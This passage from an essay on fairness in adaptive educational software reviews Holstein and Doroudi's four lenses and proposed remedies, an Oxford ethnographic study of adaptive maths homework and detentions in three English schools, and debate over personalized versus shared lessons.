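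### Four lenses on the same software

A fourth group of researchers thinks the conflict lies largely in schools and in the values that software promotes, rather than in the model. Holstein and Doroudi's chapter, which examines educational AI through four "lenses", is a good guide to this view because it also covers the technical problems.

The *system* lens covers everything except the AI itself, such as cost, language, the interface and how people use it. For example, most tutoring programs are designed for one student per screen, but in some cultures students tend to work on them together. The software then treats two students' knowledge as one student's. In another cited study, African American students showed more scientific reasoning when a virtual character spoke African American Vernacular English than when it spoke Mainstream American English.

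The *data* lens concerns whose information shaped the product. Teachers and students who volunteer to test early versions tend to be relatively privileged, so a company may fit its design to them before anyone else has tried it. A program trained to score essays using teachers' grades can also learn the teachers' biases.

The *algorithm* lens covers both models that fit the majority better than smaller groups and simple rules not learned from data. One such rule, a proposed grading scheme, rewards students for judging their own work accurately. Holstein and Doroudi warn that it can give weaker students much lower grades than they would otherwise get.

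The *human–algorithm* lens concerns what people do with the output. Two dashboards could use the same estimates, and one might lead a teacher to question her low opinion of a student while the other confirms it.

Computer scientists have mostly used the data and algorithm lenses, while researchers who study learning and software design have mostly used the other two. Holstein and Doroudi think fairer tools will need all four. They also debate six remedies.

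| Remedy | Objection | Holstein and Doroudi's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Give developers better ways to find and fix unequal effects | Companies may hide bad results, and fixing one inequity may cause another | Add outside audits, choose trade-offs openly and keep checking |
| Have software admit uncertainty and let people overrule it | People may stop trusting useful software | Careful design can help people trust it only when they should |
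| Make equity one of the software's goals | It may hold advanced students back | Make the trade-off deliberately, and look for designs that soften it |
| Involve a wider range of students and teachers in design | They may want methods that don't work, and separate designs may stigmatize groups | Combine their knowledge with researchers', and design with the groups concerned |
| Use AI where teaching is missing, as in a long strike | Governments may use it as an excuse not to fix schools | The danger is serious, and the field should keep discussing how to prevent it |
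| Use AI to help teachers notice their own biases | The AI may be biased too | Show teachers where they and the AI disagree, without telling them what to do |

Holstein and Doroudi's reply about governments is their weakest, since discussion won't stop a district from cutting teachers. Their most useful idea for Ines and Tom comes from their defense of making equity a goal. Many tutoring programs let one student reach chapter 25 while a classmate is on chapter 3. Holstein and Doroudi suggest keeping the class on roughly the same material and giving faster students harder work on it. Tom would do harder ratio problems instead of moving on to the next course. He would lose some speed, and Ines would need help with fractions alongside the ratio lesson, but they could still learn from the same discussion.

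### Adaptive homework in three English schools

The most detailed classroom evidence for the fourth view comes from a project at Oxford. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Research foundations* explains that the project uses the philosopher Nancy Fraser's account of justice. On this account, fairness requires schools to share out resources, recognize students' different needs and backgrounds, and give students and teachers a say.

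Couceiro, Eynon and Hakimi (2026), in *Uncovering Edtech's Embedded Values*, report on three secondary schools. A researcher spent 10 to 14 weeks in each school, and the data include 173 classroom observations and 67 student interviews. All three schools used an adaptive program that the researchers call Strobe Maths, mostly for homework. It builds a profile of each student from the first 100 questions, then personalizes the work.

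The teachers' main screens showed how much homework students had finished, how long it took and when they did it. Teachers said they didn't have time to look at the more detailed information available. At one school, teachers displayed the figures to the class and gave detentions to students who hadn't done enough. A 12-year-old complained that she got a detention for finishing 90% in 12 minutes, while someone who spent 40 minutes and finished 20% did not. She wanted a pass mark of 80% instead. The software had personalized the questions, but the school still needed a standard for judging the work, and she and her teachers disagreed about whether to judge effort or results.

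The pressure to finish also corrupted the data the program relied on. Some students guessed until they were right, used AI apps or paid classmates £1 to £5 to do the work. One student who used an app when she was "really, really struggling" knew that doing so would put her at the wrong level. A better model might have detected some of this, but the school could have removed much of the reason for it by changing its detention policy.

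Staffing also mattered. One school sent students who broke its behavior rules to a room with devices so they could keep up with their lessons. It assigned about 70 students a day to a room built for 27, and fewer than 20% were using the software at any given time. Many seemed to need help, but there were too few staff to give it. In another school's support rooms, adults were often free to sit with students, and the researcher saw one boy become more engaged when an assistant talked him through the questions.

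Couceiro and colleagues conclude that software like this can deepen existing inequities. Their observations show convincingly how that could happen, but they didn't measure learning or compare these students with similar students given paper homework. That comparison matters because schools also give detentions for unfinished paper worksheets, and students copy those too.

By contrast, a trial of a different adaptive program, Maths-Whizz, provides good evidence that adaptive software needn't leave poorer students behind. *Evaluation of Whizz Education*, by the English research organization NFER, reports that pupils given the program made one extra month's progress in math, and those eligible for free school meals made two. The trial doesn't refute what the Oxford researcher saw, because an average can rise while students in a crowded room get very little.

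In *Algorithmic bias and discrimination through digitalization in education*, Eynon argues more broadly that technical fixes are worthwhile but reduce a dispute about justice to a calculation. She wants teachers, students and others to help decide whether and how schools use AI. She seems right about who should choose the goal, but she gives less guidance on what to do when those people disagree, as the 218 educators in the earlier studies often did.

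### Separate screens and shared lessons

Another objection is that students lose chances to learn from each other when they work on separate screens, even if the software is accurate and the school is well run. When everyone works on the same problem, a student can hear how a classmate solved it and ask a question that may expose a skipped step. Such exchanges are harder when each student has a different problem.

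In *Does Anyone Really Want Tech-Enabled 'Personalized Learning'?* (Ferlazzo, 2026), the math teacher Michael Pershan argues that better technology won't make personalized instruction popular, because "most people prefer social learning". He notes that very rich families could hire full-time tutors but usually send their children to ordinary private schools. But these families often also hire tutors, so they seem to want both shared lessons and individual help. Parents' preferences also don't show which arrangement is fairer to a student who is behind.

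As Rabanera complained, separate work can also make students feel like a list of things they can't do. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Equity in EdTech Workshop* quotes a teacher whose students work toward a score of 100 in an English program. Their scores rise quickly until they make a mistake, and then they have to do more practice. The teacher thought the theory was good but said students found the experience "very negative".

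Critics of personalization sometimes forget that whole-class teaching leaves students out too. Holstein and Doroudi write that one-size-fits-all teaching tends to widen gaps, and Chung and colleagues note that fixed sequences usually suit the median student. If Ines can't follow the ratio lesson, she isn't really sharing it with Tom, even though they are in the same room. A class could discuss one problem together and then practice separately, which would keep some of the benefits of both approaches. Trials could test how to divide the time, and the best split may depend on how much students' levels vary.

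### What each account would change

The four accounts would send a school and a developer to work on different things.

| Where the conflict lies | What a developer would do | What a school would do |
|---|---|---|
| In the goal | State what the software maximizes, and set a floor for each group's learning | Choose a standard of fairness before choosing a product |
| In the estimates | Use more evidence than right and wrong answers, and test the model on students who are behind | Check students' levels on paper, and let teachers correct them |
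| In checking | Record the reason for each decision, and report results by group and skill | Require access to those records in the contract |
| In schools and values | Design with teachers, and make understanding more prominent than minutes on the dashboard | Stop punishing students over minutes, provide staff to help and protect shared lessons |

A school could often find out easily which of these applies to Ines. If a short paper quiz shows that she knows fractions and the program still has her reviewing them, its estimate is wrong. If she doesn't know them, her teacher can look at how long she has practiced and whether anyone helped her. If the school can't get those records, one problem is that it can't check how the program is working for her. If the estimates are good and she has practiced enough but is still falling behind, the school should ask what the program is designed to maximize.

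The remedies can also conflict. A model that uses more information about Ines may estimate her knowledge better, but it will be harder for her teacher to question. A rule like "three right answers in a row" is easy to check, but it goes wrong for slow learners far more often than for fast ones.
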